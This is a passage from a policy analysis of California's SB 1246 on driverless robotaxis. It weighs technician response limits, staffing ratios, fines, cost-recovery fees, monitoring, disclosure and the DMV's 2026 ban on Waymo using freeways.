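The March version of the bill was much stricter than the final law. It gave technicians ten minutes to reach the scene. In May, Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, relaxed this to 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The March version also required one remote worker for every three cars, and the May amendments changed this to one for every five. The May ratio would have required 200 people on duty for a fleet of 1,000 cars, compared with about 23 at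 Waymo's February ratio. The official summary of the final law includes no ratio, but the law requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions a company may have at once.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that has studied driving automation for more than 15 years, objected to both numbers. Its *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) argues that a ten-minute limit ignores geography and traffic, and that a staffing ratio is unrelated to how often cars send help requests. The foundation would prefer performance-based rules, and it wanted California to see how its 2024 law worked before adding another.

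Reason is right to oppose a fixed ratio of staff to cars. A company whose cars rarely ask for help needs fewer people than one whose cars ask constantly, and a fixed ratio would give neither company an incentive to improve its software. Reason's objection to the time limit is less convincing, because the time a crew waits for a technician is itself a measure of performance. Allowing the company to miss the limit in one case out of ten was a sensible way to account for bad traffic.

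To keep a road crew of six technicians on duty in a city at all times, a company would need to cover 1,008 hours a week, or about 25 full-time employees. If each retrieval takes 40 minutes, the six can clear nine cars an hour, which is plenty on a normal day. The 62 retrievals after the blackout would have taken them about seven hours, even with clear streets, so the company would also need tow trucks on call for nights like that.

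The June version of the bill could have made this harder, because it let a company use an outside contractor only if the contractor employed at least 50 technicians. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) called the threshold "seemingly arbitrary", since a small local tow company might reach the car sooner. The committee's staff also saw advantages in the threshold, such as new jobs and technicians who know the vehicles. The union SEIU California sponsored the bill, so safety may not have been the only reason for a rule that favours large employers.

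### Fines and fees

From July 2028, a company can be fined up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an ambulance, fire engine or police car for more than 30 minutes, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Other violations can bring fines of up to $5,000. City and county lawyers can sue, and their governments keep the money.

The 30 minutes start when officials ask for a technician, so the larger fine would not have applied to the car on Nueces Street, which was gone within three minutes. If an officer moves the car after 25 minutes, the company also avoids the larger fine, because a public employee did its work. No decent crew would leave a car in the way just so the fine applies, so the larger fine punishes a company mainly when responders can't move the car themselves.

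A fee for responders' time would fill that gap. In July, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan announced plans for a "cost recovery fee" that would apply when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. Her office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that the companies "need to do better" but were "always working with us", and that the city had seen improvements.

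Such a fee would address the complaint about unpaid work, but it might change little else. If an officer's time costs the city $150 an hour, an invented figure, the half hour at Redwood City would have cost Waymo $75. Keeping a technician on standby costs far more, so a company that considered only money would leave the work to the police and pay the fee.

Charging for false reports could also do harm. If the company has to pay whenever an unresponsive passenger turns out to be asleep, its staff may wait longer before calling 911. Charging a fee only when a car blocks a crew or has to be moved would avoid this.

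### Monitoring and disclosure

Of these remedies, only continuous monitoring relieves people at the scene of having to notice the problem, but having people do the monitoring would be expensive. With one person for every ten cars, a fleet of 4,000 would need 400 people watching when all the cars were out, compared with the roughly 70 remote staff Waymo had on duty in February. The monitors would spend most of their shifts watching cars drive normally, and people tend to miss rare events in such work.

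Software that looks for odd patterns, such as a car passing the same spot four times, would cost much less. It might have caught the car in the Scottsdale parking lot within a few loops, and may in fact have done so. But neither kind of monitoring would have helped in Redwood City, where Waymo knew exactly what was wrong.

Disclosure would show whether any of this was working. SB 1246 requires companies to give the DMV quarterly data on how quickly their technicians arrive and on obstructions, immobilised cars and requests from emergency officials, and the DMV must publish summary statistics. That would be a big improvement on the current records. However, SB 1246's official summary does not mention calls from riders or bystanders, so the public still may not learn how many faults were noticed only by those two groups.

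Waymo has preferred to explain itself privately, as it did after the Austin shooting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the blocked ambulance there as a test of whether safety concerns are handled in public or directly with officials. A private briefing can include details that a company would not share with competitors, and it may be more useful to a fire chief than a public hearing. But it gives nothing to check to residents and independent researchers, who are among the people the company relies on for help.

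More information can also burden dispatchers. SB 1246 requires companies to tell local governments about a "fleetwide emergency or system failure". The Assembly committee's staff warned that the June wording could cover a fault in just a few cars, and that minor alerts might overwhelm dispatchers. The final law's summary refers to failures that may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response, which should rule out some minor alerts.

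### Taking the cars off the road

The new law won't take effect for almost two years, but the state can act much faster through a company's permit. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November 2026, one day after a camera caught one of its cars trying to pass a highway patrol blockade. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV also cited three Waymos that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said that nobody was hurt there and that it was working with the state to resume freeway trips. It also restricted freeway service in other markets while it reviewed its performance.

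Under a ban like this, highway officers and road workers don't have to notice or move anything. But riders' trips are slower, and some of the problem may move to city streets with the cars. The ban also gives the company a strong reason to fix the software, which a $75 bill would not.

Cities have no such power. The police notices that California introduced in July carry no set fine, and the DMV decides how they affect a permit, according to FOX 11's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego transport officials called for more local control over how driverless vehicles operate in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. Local officials know their own streets and pay for the crews who clear them, which is a good reason to give them a say. But a company operating in dozens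 of neighbouring cities would struggle with different rules in each. SB 1246 gives cities some power by letting them enforce the state's rules in court, but only from 2028.
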